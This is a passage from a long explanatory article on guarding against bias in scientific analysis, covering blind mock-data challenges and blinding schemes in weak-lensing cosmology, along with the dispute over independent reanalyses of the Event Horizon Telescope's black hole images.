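In redshift space, the teams fitted the average of ten cubes but reported the uncertainty for a single cube. Chance should therefore have moved their estimates by only about 1/√10, or 0.32, of the reported uncertainty. A correct method would miss by more than the reported uncertainty only 0.16% of the time, so a miss that large would have been strong evidence of bias.

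The test is a much weaker check on the stated uncertainties. If a team had made them half the proper size, an unbiased estimate would still have fallen within them about 89% of the time. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not settle whether the uncertainties were right.

BACCO's clustering amplitude was off by about one stated uncertainty, which is about three times the error that chance should produce. Its team suspected that the error came from a part of the power spectrum that describes how clustering depends on direction, where the emulator's typical error was about 10%. They had not noticed the problem before because their earlier tests used about a ninth of the volume. When they left this part out, the estimate moved by about half a stated uncertainty and was consistent with the truth. They already knew the true value when they made this correction, and they say it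 needs further tests.

A method can therefore be accurate enough for one survey but not for a more precise one. An earlier mock challenge, described in Beutler, Seo and colleagues (2016), *The clustering of galaxies in the completed SDSS-III Baryon Oscillation Spectroscopic Survey*, checked a power spectrum method for only one survey, the final BOSS sample of 1.2 million galaxies. The systematic errors were well below the statistical ones, which was reassuring for BOSS. But a systematic error one third as large as the statistical error in one survey would equal the statistical error in a survey with nine times the volume.

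The void-size team had assumed ranges for three minor parameters that turned out to exclude the true values. Luckily, correcting the ranges barely changed the team's estimate of the matter density. The researchers also admit they were too cautious. They discarded the smaller voids because their first results implied a different number of galaxies from the catalogue's. Once they knew the true values, they found that the results with the smaller voids had been more accurate and more precise.

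The nearest-neighbour team tried three versions of the galaxy recipe and chose one because its results agreed across different parts of the data. That version proved to be the least biased, which is modest but useful evidence that internal checks can pick the right model when nobody knows the answer.

### From the planted world to the real one

Passing such a test shows that a method works on data like the planted data. LIGO's test came close to the real task because the noise was real and only the wave was artificial. The radio astronomers who added artificial alien signals to real recordings had the same advantage, but the Beyond-2pt catalogues were entirely artificial.

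Three of the methods that passed assume the same general type of galaxy recipe that the organisers used, which Krause and colleagues call an inherent advantage. Hiding the parameters does not test an assumption that the organisers and entrants share.

Krause and colleagues want future challenges to include realistic observational defects and many catalogues with different parameters, so that the challenges can test coverage as well as bias. The galaxy models should fit existing observations but rest on different assumptions from the methods under test. They concede that no current set of simulations fully matches the observations.

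### Challenges wear out

Krause and colleagues have kept the true values secret so that others can still enter. But each team that has already entered can work out the answer from its own estimate and how far that estimate was from the truth. The teams agreed not to share their values, which keeps the test blind for newcomers, but the original teams will need new catalogues to test an improved method.

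The light cone has another leak. After the first round, the organisers disclosed that it came from AbacusSummit, a public collection of simulations with 97 sets of cosmological parameters, so newcomers know that the answer is one of at most 97. Worse, the nearest-neighbour and density-split teams train their networks on AbacusSummit, so a network trained the same way could already have seen the test data. Neither team entered the light-cone challenge, so this did not affect the first results.

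A public challenge can lose its value even if nobody cheats. If researchers keep the methods that do well on it and abandon the others, the remaining methods will gradually become suited to that particular set of catalogues. Fresh data for each round would prevent this, though large simulations take a lot of computing.

To attract methods that were not yet well tested, the organisers also let teams withdraw after seeing their results, and hid the teams' names when they first showed the results. No team withdrew, so the published list includes every entry. It would still have been safer to let teams remove their names but not their results, since readers need to know how many methods failed more than whose they were. Even under that rule, a team could avoid a failure by not entering. Only three of the eight analyses have a result for the light cone, the most realistic of the catalogues.

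## Hiding the result until the analysis is fixed

The teams in the Beyond-2pt challenge learned the right answer only after they had committed to their own. Nobody knows the right answer for the real sky, but analysts usually know which answer to expect because other teams have published their results. When their own result matches, they may conclude that the work is finished. Many teams therefore blind their analyses by hiding the result from themselves. They *unblind*, or reveal, it only once they have stopped making changes.

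### How an expected answer biases a measurement

Suppose a cosmologist is using lensing to measure S_8, a number that describes how strongly matter clusters. The true value is 0.80, but earlier papers have led her to expect 0.83. Her program contains two mistakes, one that lowers the result by 0.06 and one that raises it by 0.03, so she first gets 0.77. This looks too low, so she searches her code, corrects the first mistake and gets 0.83. Because this matches what she expected, she stops searching and publishes a value that is 0.03 too high. If she had expected 0.77, she would have published her first result with both mistakes in it.

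She has done nothing dishonest, and her one correction was a real improvement. The bias comes from her decision about when to stop.

In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low because he had used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, and that later measurements rose gradually instead of jumping to the right value. Feynman thought that physicists who got a number far above Millikan's had looked for a reason why it was wrong, while those who got a number close to it had not looked so hard. The same habit may explain why the results of the cosmology papers in the survey agreed too well with one another.

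The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in *Nature* in 2015 that blind analysis, already common in particle physics, should spread to fields such as biology and psychology. It can be as simple as having a colleague add a secret number to the data, or swap the group labels, so that the analysts don't know which patients took the drug while they decide which odd cases to exclude.

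Small biases matter in cosmology because the disputes are about small differences. *Status of the S_8 Tension* (2026), a review of the disagreement over how strongly matter clumps, points out that gaps of two to three standard deviations can depend on calibration shifts of less than 1%. For S_8, 1% is about 0.008, or two-thirds of the uncertainty in the Dark Energy Survey's six-year result. The review adds that researchers seldom quantify confirmation bias, and recommends that they examine a survey's blinding as closely as its calibration.

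### Where to hide the result

Particle physicists can often hide the part of the data where a new particle would show up, and test their methods on the rest. Muir, Bernstein and colleagues (2020), in *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments*, explain that cosmologists can't do this because information about the matter density is spread through all the data, leaving no part free for testing.

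Cosmologists instead alter the data or the results. Muir and colleagues set two main requirements. The alteration must be able to move the result into or out of the range people expect, so that they cannot tell whether the real result falls within it. It must also leave faults in the data visible and not create new ones. These requirements conflict, and each point in the analysis where the result can be hidden has its own weakness.

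| What the team alters | How | What this protects | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of galaxy shapes | Multiply all the distortions by a secret factor | The lensing result, even from people who measure the correlations | Lensing no longer agrees with galaxy positions |
| Estimated galaxy distances | Shift some of them by secret amounts | The lensing result | Independent distance estimates may reveal the shift |
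| Summary statistics | Add the difference between two theoretical predictions | All the parameters the team chooses to shift | Good data may fit the model slightly worse |
| Final parameters | Add a secret number, or remove the axis labels from plots | The printed values only | Someone can easily undo it, even by accident |

Muir and colleagues say that altering the original images is probably impossible unless a team replaces them all with simulated ones. A catalogue is easier to alter. If a team makes all the distortions in the galaxies' shapes 5% stronger, matter appears to clump about 5% more. But the galaxies' positions still reflect the real clumping, so a team that combines positions with shapes will see a disagreement that looks like a fault.

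Hiding only the final parameters causes no such trouble, but it gives little protection. Someone may forget to run the code that hides them, or may plot the theoretical curve for a familiar set of parameters over the measured correlations and see that it fits.

Researchers can also hide a result by altering a quantity the analysis depends on. *AMICO galaxy clusters in KiDS-1000* (2025) used the number of galaxy clusters to estimate cosmological parameters, which requires knowing what fraction of clusters the search finds. The researchers altered that fraction for all but the clearest detections, because a strange number of those would have revealed the alteration.

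### The Muir transformation

Muir and colleagues proposed altering the summary statistics with a formula that the Dark Energy Survey and several other projects now use:

blinded d = measured d + d(θ_ref + Δ) − d(θ_ref)

Here d(θ) is the theoretical prediction for a statistic when the parameters are θ. The reference values θ_ref are public, and the shift Δ is secret. The formula adds the change that Δ would cause in the statistic if the universe had the reference parameters.

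Suppose that the only parameter is the clustering amplitude, σ_8, and that the statistic is d = 100 × σ_8². The survey measures 60.84, which corresponds to σ_8 = 0.78. The reference value is 0.82 and the secret shift is 0.05. The formula adds

100 × 0.87² − 100 × 0.82² = 75.69 − 67.24 = 8.45

The analysts therefore see 69.29, which they read as σ_8 = 0.832. The apparent shift is 0.052 instead of the secret 0.05, because the added amount was right for a universe with σ_8 = 0.82 and the real value is 0.78. This is harmless because the two shifts don't need to match.

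A small discrepancy could still matter when analysts compare two statistics. Suppose the second statistic is 100 × σ_8, with a measured value of 78. The formula adds 5, and the analysts read 83 as σ_8 = 0.830. The two statistics agreed perfectly before blinding and now differ by 0.002, which nobody would notice with an uncertainty of 0.02. If a fault had made the second statistic 72 instead, the analysts would read 0.770 from it and 0.832 from the first. They would still find the fault, because the gap of 0.062 is almost the same as the real gap of 0.060.

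The false disagreement grows with both the secret shift and the distance between the true parameters and the reference. Muir and colleagues measured it by χ², the total misfit between data and model, in 100 simulated surveys with 457 statistics each. They shifted σ_8 by up to 0.12 either way, about three times the expected uncertainty, and also shifted *w*, the number that describes dark energy. In every case blinding added less than 30 to χ², and χ² varies by about 30 by chance. In a harsher test, where the true parameters were implausibly far from the reference, blinding added more than 30 in 4 of 100 cases.

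Muir and colleagues also found that blinding can cause false alarms. In two of the first 100 cases, it unintentionally shifted a parameter to the edge of its allowed range, which analysts normally take as a sign of trouble. They suggest that when this happens, one designated person could check whether the blinding was responsible.

### The Dark Energy Survey's three stages

The Dark Energy Survey used this formula as the second of three layers of blinding in its analysis of the first three years of data. Amon, Gruen and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure for galaxy shapes in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results*.

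1. **Shapes.** The team rescaled the galaxies' ellipticities by a secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1. They removed this layer after the catalogue had passed its tests, for instance for distortion patterns that lensing should not produce. Three methods of estimating the galaxies' distances also had to agree, the team had to fix the model and the analysis choices, and all the relevant papers had to complete a first round of internal review.
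2. **Correlations.** The measurement program applied Muir and colleagues' formula automatically, with the same secret shift each time. Before going further, the team fixed the range of scales and the priors, and checked that two separate programs measured the same correlations.
3. **Parameters.** The plots had no numbers on the axes for the cosmological parameters. The team revealed the numbers once the model fitted the data and the different kinds of correlation agreed with one another, with a probability above 0.01 in each test.

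Amon and colleagues call their threshold of 0.01 arbitrary, but it helped that they had set it in advance. When they compared one of the four distance groups with the other three, the probability was 0.014. They ran 13 such tests, which would have a 17% chance of producing at least one value that low if they were independent, so the result is not alarming. But a team that disliked its result could have used the 0.014 as a reason to remove that group.

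The team listed any changes made after this point in an appendix, so that readers could separate them from the original plan. They also kept their planned model of how neighbouring galaxies line up without lensing, even though a later comparison showed that a simpler model fitted well enough and would have reduced the uncertainty on S_8 by about 15%. In one version of the analysis, using the simpler model and fixing the mass of neutrinos raised S_8 from 0.772 to 0.788, closer to the value from the microwave background. If the team had switched models at that stage, readers could not have known whether the better agreement had influenced the choice. Amon and colleagues recommend making such comparisons before unblinding.

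During the last blind stage of Abbott and colleagues' six-year analysis, several consistency tests failed, and a parameter describing the distances to one of the six groups of foreground galaxies ended up at the edge of its range. The team reviewed most of its software and repeated the blind analysis three times, but never found the cause. After they dropped all data involving that group, every test passed, and they unblinded the result. They later confirmed that including the group would barely have changed it.

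The researchers did not know the value of S_8 when they dropped the group, so they cannot have dropped it to get a value they preferred. But they still don't know what was wrong with the group, and the same fault could also affect the data they kept.

### One altered version or several candidates

*The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (2025), which measured the shapes of 107 million galaxies, also used Muir and colleagues' formula. *DESI-DR1 3 × 2-pt analysis* (2025) used it too, shifting only the matter density and the clustering amplitude. The analysts in these projects work with a single altered dataset and do not see the real result until the end.

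Other teams give the analysts several versions of the data, one of which is real. For *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026), an outside collaborator produced three versions of the galaxies' distance distribution and shifted two of them. The researchers applied every analysis choice to all three, so they could not favour the real answer. However, this method hides less than shifting a single version, because if all three give a low S_8, the analysts know that the real one is low too.

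Hyper Suprime-Cam, a survey with a Japanese telescope in Hawaii, originally gave its analysts several catalogues, each with a different error in the strength of the distortions. This would not have hidden the result of a later reanalysis, *Hyper Suprime-Cam Y3 results* (2025), which compared how strongly the same foreground matter distorts galaxies at different distances, because a common factor cancels out of such ratios. The team instead made versions of the data with different shifts in the distances of the two most distant groups of galaxies, which it had not calibrated well by another method. The survey's earlier result was public, so the team chose shifts that kept every version consistent with it, to prevent the analysts from identifying the real version by comparison. The team also encrypted the shifts so that only a colleague outside the analysis could read them.

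The Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS) has blinded its analyses by altering either the galaxies' shapes or their distances, according to a comparison of surveys in *Euclid preparation. XCV. Cosmology Likelihood for Observables in Euclid (CLOE)* (Joudaki, Pettorino and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the software for Euclid, a European space telescope that is mapping galaxies. Euclid plans several layers of blinding and testing, run by different groups. The software did not yet include blinding, but Joudaki and colleagues expect Muir and colleagues' formula to be easy to add because the program already computes predictions for any set of parameters.

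The DECADE paper reports that comparable surveys made few or no changes to their analyses after unblinding. This is reassuring, but it cannot show how much bias the blinding prevented, because nobody knows what the same people would have done if they had seen their results earlier.

### Blinding an analysis that uses neural networks

Muir and colleagues' formula needs a theoretical prediction for each number it alters. Theory predicts how strongly matter clumps on average, but not where in the sky each clump will be, so it gives no prediction for each point on a map. Adding the difference between two simulated maps would put simulated clumps on top of the real ones. A team can instead apply the formula to the few numbers that its network extracts from the map, using the average output over many simulations as the prediction. The team would still have to test how well the alteration preserves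 its consistency checks, as Muir and colleagues did for pair correlations.

Multiplying the galaxies' distortions by a secret factor alters the map, but a network may detect the change. Muir and colleagues warn that this resembles a change in the clustering amplitude only where gravity's effects are still simple. If the factor is 1.05, pair correlations are multiplied by 1.05², as they would be in a universe with a 5% higher clustering amplitude. Correlations among three points are multiplied by 1.05³, an increase of 16%. In a universe that really had the higher amplitude, gravity would also have sharpened the clumps, and in the simplest approximation these correlations would be multiplied by 1.05⁴, an increase of 22%. An analyst would therefore infer an amplitude 5% higher from the pairs but only 3.7% higher from the triplets.

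A network that uses the whole map can be affected by all such mismatches. The blinded map may therefore look out-of-distribution and trigger the checks meant to detect a wrong simulator. The analysts would not know whether the blinding or the simulator had triggered them.

The Dark Energy Survey's *Cosmological constraints from second and third-order shear statistics* (2025) faced a milder form of this problem, using correlations among pairs and triplets of galaxies but no maps. The team measured both from a catalogue with altered galaxy shapes and hid the parameter values in its plots, so it saw only the differences between datasets. Before unblinding, it used 50 simulated surveys with realistic noise to find the ranges of shift in the result and gain in precision to expect from adding the triplets. The real data had to fall within those ranges. Teams that use networks could copy this test,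 since it checks a new method against a conventional one without revealing either result.

Networks also give analysts more choices. Suppose ten networks do equally well on simulated maps, but their estimates of S_8 from the real map scatter around 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.81. A team that expects 0.81 can probably find a network that gives it, and then think of a technical reason to prefer that network.

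In one way this is easier to prevent than the corresponding problem in a conventional analysis. Researchers train and compare the networks on simulations alone, so they can choose one, or decide to average all ten, before they open the real data. Some checks need the real data, such as Pierre and colleagues' score for how much different networks disagree about the BOSS galaxies. But that score depends only on the differences between the posteriors, so it stays the same if a colleague adds the same secret number to every network's estimate. The team can then use the score without seeing the true result.

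Many of these analyses reuse data for which other researchers have already published results, as the survey's own simulation-based lensing results did. This leaves few ways to hide the result. *Cosmological Constraints from Cluster Abundances, Weak Lensing, and Galaxy Clustering* (2025) also uses data from the survey's first three years, which the survey had already unblinded for an earlier paper. The team therefore left the catalogue and the correlations unaltered and added random shifts to the final parameters, of up to five times the uncertainty for the cosmological ones. Such shifts can still hide whether a new method agrees with the old one, but anyone with the unaltered catalogue can run the new method on it and find out, so the protection depends on researchers choosing not to do so.

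### Delay, leaks and late corrections

Blinding takes time. Muir and colleagues concede that a team using their formula has to repeat its final calculations after unblinding. They suggest the delay can be useful, because it makes busy people stop and ask whether the analysis is ready. For Abbott and colleagues, most of the extra work was investigating a fault they would have wanted to investigate anyway.

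Leaks are harder to rule out. Anyone who feeds a row of zeros into Muir and colleagues' program gets back the secret additions, which in the example above would be 8.45, and can subtract them from the data. Muir and colleagues accept that their method requires some trust. Encryption helps prevent accidental leaks, but it doesn't stop someone who holds the key from telling others what the additions are.

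The UNIONS analysis discloses that, near the end of the project, its main authors accidentally learned which version was real. It states that they had already written most of the paper and that the knowledge did not affect their choices. Readers have to take the second claim on trust, but the disclosure lets them decide how much weight to give the result. An accident at that stage also does less harm than one before the team has chosen its methods.

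When a team finds a mistake after unblinding, it seems better to correct it and publish both the original and corrected values, with an explanation. *Status of the S_8 Tension* describes a strict rule under which a team may not change its analysis once it has seen the parameters. Taken literally, this would force researchers to publish a number they know is wrong. After submitting their paper, Abbott and colleagues found that parallel parts of their program had used different settings for a correction factor. They measured the effect on the average parameter values, which was less than 2% of the uncertainty, and kept the original numbers with a note about the error.

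Publishing both values does not remove the bias completely. After unblinding, a team with a surprising result will probably search for mistakes again, while a team with the expected result probably will not. Blinding can ensure only that both teams did the same checks beforehand.

A more basic difficulty is that a discovery can look like a fault. Muir and colleagues give the example of dark energy, which astronomers found because no single model without it fit both nearby and distant exploding stars. A blind team that treated this mismatch as a failed test might have discarded the distant stars. Muir and colleagues therefore want teams to decide in advance which comparisons are checks and which are results. This protects anticipated discoveries, but an unexpected one could still fail a check.

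### Why blinding cannot correct a wrong model

Blinding removes one reason for making bad choices, but it does not make the model right. In the earlier example, the instrument adds 0.3 to every reading and the true value is 0.5. The researcher could ask a colleague to add a secret number to each of her 100 readings, choose her statistics and priors without knowing the result, and pass every test she had planned. When her colleague removed the secret number, she would still get 0.79 ± 0.10.

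Agreement between blind surveys doesn't rule out an error they all share. Abbott and colleagues compare S_8 values of 0.815 from KiDS, 0.780 from Hyper Suprime-Cam and 0.783 from their own lensing data, which are consistent within their uncertainties. The teams hid their results from themselves while choosing their methods, so the agreement is less likely to come from researchers adjusting their work to match one another. But if every team underestimated how much gas galaxies blow out, and mistook its effect for a lower clustering amplitude, all three values would be too low.

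## Repeating the analysis independently: the black hole images

As with the three lensing surveys, repeating an analysis independently protects only against errors that the repetitions don't share. The Event Horizon Telescope is a good example, because researchers have been reanalysing the same few nights of its data since 2019, and one group got a different answer.

The Event Horizon Telescope is a network of radio telescopes on several continents that observe the same object together. In April 2017 it observed the centre of M87, a galaxy about 55 million light-years away. Astronomers already believed that a black hole of several billion solar masses lay there. Einstein's theory predicts that such an object will appear as a dark patch, called the shadow, inside a ring of light bent by its gravity. In 2019 the collaboration published an image of a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, about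 as wide as an orange on the Moon would look from the Earth.

### Why many images fit the same data

Seeing anything that small at a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres would take a dish nearly as wide as the Earth. The network instead combines the recordings from pairs of telescopes. Each pair measures a *visibility*, which is the strength and position of stripes of one particular width and direction in the image:

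V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

Here I is the brightness at each point of the sky, and u and v give the separation of the two telescopes in wavelengths. Telescopes that are further apart measure finer stripes. With the visibility for every possible separation, we could calculate the image exactly. But the seven telescopes that observed M87 were at only five sites, which form ten pairs. The Earth's rotation changes the separations during the night, so each pair measures more than one, but most separations still go unmeasured.

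A toy example shows what this does. Suppose that an image is a row of four patches with brightnesses a, b, c and d, and that the telescopes measure only two things:

a + b + c + d = 6
a − b + c − d = 2

The image (4, 0, 0, 2) fits both measurements and looks like a slice through a ring, with a dark gap between two bright edges. A single blob, (0, 2, 4, 0), and a nearly even glow, (2, 1, 2, 1), fit equally well. Measuring the same two numbers more precisely would not help to choose between them. An astronomer has to add an assumption, such as that smooth images are more likely, which would favour the even glow.

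*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019) describes the assumptions behind the images. One is that brightness cannot be negative, which is safe. Another is that the light comes from within a limited area, the *field of view*, and the paper warns that the wrong limit can create false structure. This matters for M87 because the measurements have a gap. The closest pair of separate sites is sensitive to stripes about 150 microarcseconds wide, while telescopes at the same site detect only structures hundreds of times larger. The galaxy's jet, a stream of matter shooting out from the centre, could have features of intermediate size that the network hardly constrains.

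The atmosphere also delays the waves by a different amount above each telescope. This shifts the *phase* of each visibility, which gives the position of the stripes. Astronomers can cancel these errors by adding the phases around a triangle of telescopes. Suppose the true phases for the pairs AB, BC and CA are 20°, 30° and −10°, and the air adds 50° at A, −70° at B and 10° at C. Each pair measures its true phase plus the first telescope's error minus the second's, so the measured phases are 140°, −50° and −50°. All three are wrong, but they add up to 40°, as the true phases do. This sum is called a *closure phase*. Using only closure phases loses some information, since seven telescopes give 21 phases but only 15 independent closure phases.

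### Four teams and four artificial sources

The collaboration first split its imaging researchers into four teams. For seven weeks they worked apart, and they were not allowed to discuss their images or even which data looked unreliable. Two teams used CLEAN, the standard method in radio astronomy, which builds up an image from points of light. The other two used a newer method, regularized maximum likelihood, in which a program searches for the image with the lowest score:

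score = misfit to the data − weight × preferred features

The researchers choose how much weight to give preferred features such as smoothness. All four teams obtained a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that was brighter in the south, but the ring's thickness and the pattern of brightness around it differed from team to team.

The teams worked separately so could not copy one another, but they all knew that theory predicted a ring. In a second stage, the collaboration therefore tried to remove expert judgement from the choice of settings. It simulated observations of four artificial sources designed to give visibilities broadly like those of M87: a ring, a crescent, a filled disc and a pair of blobs. Three programs then reconstructed these sources and M87 with about 49,000 combinations of settings. The collaboration kept a combination only if its image of M87 fitted the real data and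 its images of the artificial sources were, on average, accurate to within the telescope's resolution. Of these combinations, 2,131 passed. With the best settings, each program produced a ring from each of the four nights' data.

Settings that turned everything into a ring would have done badly on the disc and the blobs. The collaboration also repeated the selection, leaving out one source at a time. When it chose the settings without the disc, all three programs still reconstructed the disc as a disc. This is good evidence that the programs do not impose a ring on compact sources.

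The test on artificial sources is weaker evidence about larger sources, because all four artificial ones fitted within about 70 microarcseconds. The collaboration argued that bright emission further out would make the visibilities vary over time in a way that an image covering too small an area could not match.

### A reanalysis without a ring

The collaboration had published its data, so outsiders could repeat the analysis. In *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022) used standard tools and a field of view about a hundred times wider, and found no ring. According to *Independent reanalysis of the M87 galactic center radio observational data*, a summary of their study, their images show a bright core with knots that seem to belong to the jet. The three researchers suggest that the ring appeared because the network had too few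 measurements of structures about 40 microarcseconds across.

The reply came in June 2022, in the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration's *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data*. It said that the new study rested on a flawed understanding of the data and methods, that the data do not constrain the large-scale jet, and that four independent analyses had found the ring. In *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022), Miyoshi, Kato and Makino went through the four:

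- One team had run the collaboration's own software.
- Another had used essentially the same method as the collaboration.
- A third had started from a ring and adjusted it to fit.
- The fourth, Carilli and Thyagarajan, had obtained a ring when their program started from a ring or a disc, but something else when it started from one point, two points or a broad blob.

They added that a neural network the collaboration had also cited was apparently trained only on compact images, so it would probably find a compact source whatever the data contained.

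These descriptions come from one side of a dispute, but the complaint about counting seems fair. Rerunning a group's software can show that the published steps lead to the published image, but not that the software's assumptions are right. The starting image can also affect the result. One of the collaboration's programs began from a blob 40 microarcseconds wide, and later researchers found that starting from a blob two or three times wider produced phantom copies of the source.

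None of this shows that the image without a ring is correct. Miyoshi and colleagues acknowledge that their program gave a different image when they started it from the collaboration's ring, so their result also depends on the starting point. It depends, too, on a field of view that includes large structures the network barely measured. In 2022 an outsider could reasonably have concluded that the ring was more likely than not, and that the number of papers supporting it was a poor guide to how likely it was.

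### How much agreement is worth

Suppose that each of three analyses has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Now suppose that all three analyses rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and that each fails if it is. The chance that all three are wrong is then at least 5%, or 50 times higher, even though each analysis is as reliable as before. Adding more analyses that rely on the same assumption would not bring the chance below 5%.

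If the three analyses have independent errors, the probability that all three are right is 0.9³, or 73%, so when they agree, the chance that their answer is wrong is at most about 0.14%. With the shared assumption, that chance is nearly 6%. A single analysis has a 10% chance of being wrong, so adding two more that share its assumption removes less than half of the risk.

Independent mistakes also tend to give different wrong answers, which people notice, unlike a mistake that several simulators share.

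One analysis that avoids the assumption is worth more than many that make it. If it is also wrong 10% of the time but for unrelated reasons, the chance that it and the other three are all wrong falls from about 5% to about 0.5%. These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody knows the chance that an unnoticed assumption is false, but they show why a critic should ask how the analyses differ before asking how many there are.

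### New observations and a new algorithm

The collaboration observed M87 again in 2018, with a telescope in Greenland added to the network. In *The persistent shadow of the supermassive black hole of M 87*, Akiyama, Alberdi and colleagues (2024) found a ring of the same size, with its brightest part in a different place. Theory predicts this because the black hole's mass sets the size of the ring and turbulent gas sets the pattern of brightness. An artefact caused by gaps between telescopes should depend on where the telescopes are, and the Greenland telescope filled some of the north–south gaps. The test is only partly independent, though, because most of the telescopes and several of the imaging programs were the same.

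The most thorough outside check so far appeared in *Nature* in November 2026. In *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87**, Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2026) applied a neural network to eight days of observations from 2017, 2018 and 2021. Thyagarajan was also one of the two researchers who did the 2022 analysis that both sides of the earlier dispute had claimed as support.

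Their method, GenDIReCT, starts with *closure invariants*, which extend closure phases to cover the signal's strength as well as its phase, so errors at a single telescope cancel out. A diffusion network, the kind that generates pictures from a written description, then uses the invariants instead of words to produce thousands of candidate images. A second network combines the candidates into one image that fits the data. The researchers repeated this about 300 times for each dataset and took the median.

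A network of this kind also has to learn what images look like, and its reconstructions rely on that as an assumption. Lai and colleagues trained theirs mostly on ordinary photographs unrelated to astronomy, but they also included simple shapes, such as rings and crescents, which could have biased the result. When they retrained the network without the shapes, the reconstructed image did not change significantly.

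The group finished their tests before applying the networks to the real data and changed nothing afterwards. They had earlier tried the method on a public challenge with synthetic data. *Towards independent event horizon imaging of the supermassive black holes* (2026) reports that in these blind tests the method recovered the right structure in every case but one, a simulation of the Milky Way's black hole at a shorter wavelength.

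For M87, the first analysis found a ring with a diameter of 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds. A second analysis, which fitted a crescent and some blobs to the same closure invariants, gave 42.3 ± 1.1. The second result supports the diameter, but it isn't evidence for a ring, because the researchers chose a ring-like model after the first analysis had found a ring.

The test most relevant to the dispute varied the field of view. Miyoshi and colleagues' work had suggested that a single elongated spot would fit better than a ring once the field was wider than about 120 microarcseconds. Lai and colleagues used fields of 128, 225 and 450 microarcseconds, and the ring appeared in all three on the day with the best data in each year. The results were less clear on days with poorer data, and most ambiguous on 25 April 2018, when the telescope in Mexico was missing. Lai and colleagues suspect that poor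 coverage also explains why the field of view had mattered so much in the earlier reanalysis of one day in 2017.

This addresses much of the criticism, but not all of it, since even the widest of the three fields is far narrower than the one Miyoshi and colleagues used. Li (2026), in *标志性首张黑洞照片经得起检验* ("The landmark first black hole photograph stands up to scrutiny"), reports that Makino remains unconvinced. Makino points to bright spots around the ring that move when the method changes, which he thinks is hard to explain if both methods are mathematically sound. Thyagarajan replies that different assumptions can give slightly different results, but that a ring still appears.

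Makino's observation is correct, but it seems to cast more doubt on the spots than on the ring. Two sound methods can produce different images from sparse data, as happened with the four patches, and the trustworthy features are those that stay the same when the method changes. The collaboration had already treated the positions of the spots as unreliable for this reason. The ring's thickness is unreliable too, ranging from 11 to 36 microarcseconds in Lai and colleagues' images, while its diameter stays between 39.9 and 43.3.

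The table sets out what each kind of difference contributed.

| What was different | Example | Errors it could reveal | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Four separate teams in 2019 | One group's habits or hopes | Anything wrong with the data or the standard methods |
| Code | Three imaging programs in 2019 | Bugs, and quirks of one program | Assumptions built into all three |
| Assumptions of the method | GenDIReCT | Effects of a starting image or of poor calibration | Faults in the shared recordings |
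| Data and instrument | 2018 observations with Greenland added | Chance noise, and some effects of gaps | Faults common to both years |
| Physics | Black hole's mass from the motions of stars | Most errors in radio imaging | Errors in how mass is converted to ring size |

The last row is the most valuable. Before the collaboration had an image, astronomers had already estimated the black hole's mass in two ways that didn't depend on the radio ring. The motions of nearby stars gave 6.6 billion solar masses, and the motions of gas gave 3.5 billion. According to Lai and colleagues, these masses correspond to rings about 42.7 and 22.6 microarcseconds across. The observed ring fits the estimate from the stars, which an artefact would do only by coincidence.

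The coincidence is possible, because the two earlier mass estimates disagreed and a ring of either size could have matched one of them. The smaller ring would also have been hard to see, since the telescope's resolution is about 20 microarcseconds. Lai and colleagues' mass estimate, 6.5 ± 0.5 billion solar masses, is less independent than their ring, because they converted the diameter to a mass using a factor of about 11 that the collaboration had worked out from simulations. But varying that factor over the whole range the collaboration found would change the mass only from 6.0 to 6.7 billion, so only a large error in this step would matter.

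### When the training images already contain a ring

In 2023, Medeiros and colleagues published a sharper image of the black hole in M87, made with PRIMO, a machine-learning method that does not use a neural network. News reports presented the image as a success for artificial intelligence. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) examines PRIMO's assumptions.

PRIMO learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes surrounded by hot gas. It breaks these into *principal components*, basic patterns that combine to form any of the snapshots. It then looks for the mixture of patterns that best fits the visibilities the telescopes measured, and uses that mixture to fill in the missing ones.

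The four patches show how much this assumption can affect the result. If every training image has a dark middle, then b and c are zero. The two measurements become a + d = 6 and a − d = 2, and the only solution is (4, 0, 0, 2), the slice through a ring. If every training image has dark ends instead, the only solution is the blob, (0, 2, 4, 0). Both solutions fit the data perfectly, and the training images determine which one the analysis produces.

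PRIMO's ring therefore adds little evidence that M87 has a ring. Its size is not fully independent of the 2019 image either, because the simulations assumed a mass of 6.5 billion suns, a value chosen partly because it came from that image. PRIMO can still help someone who already accepts the ring estimate how thin it might be, provided the simulations get the thickness right.

The real method is less rigid than the toy version. Its developers used it to reconstruct shapes other than rings. They also trained it on random compact patterns and could still recover black hole images, although this took more components. These tests are more reassuring about the ring than about the finest details, which come from correlations in the simulations between coarse structure and structure too small for the telescope to resolve.

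Doboszewski and Elder think that astronomers can trust methods they do not understand, and that the surrounding evidence matters more than knowing how a method works. They ask researchers to vary the training data, keep track of biases, and test the method where other methods have already given an answer. For results beyond those cases, they require agreement with independent lines of evidence, an argument they had developed for the first M87 image in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024). By this standard, GenDIReCT, whose networks are opaque, gives stronger evidence for the ring than PRIMO, which is easier to understand but was trained only on images of black holes.

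### The spin of the Milky Way's black hole

The collaboration has also imaged Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. It is harder to image because it changes within an hour, while the telescopes are still collecting data. The published image, from 2022, shows a ring, though a minority of the reconstructions did not. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2024), in *An independent hybrid imaging of Sgr A**, argue that this ring too is an artefact, caused by the bumpy pattern that such a sparse network produces from a single point of light. heise online's *Allegedly faulty image of Sagittarius A** reports that the collaboration rejected the criticism, saying among other things that the three researchers had ignored the source's variability.

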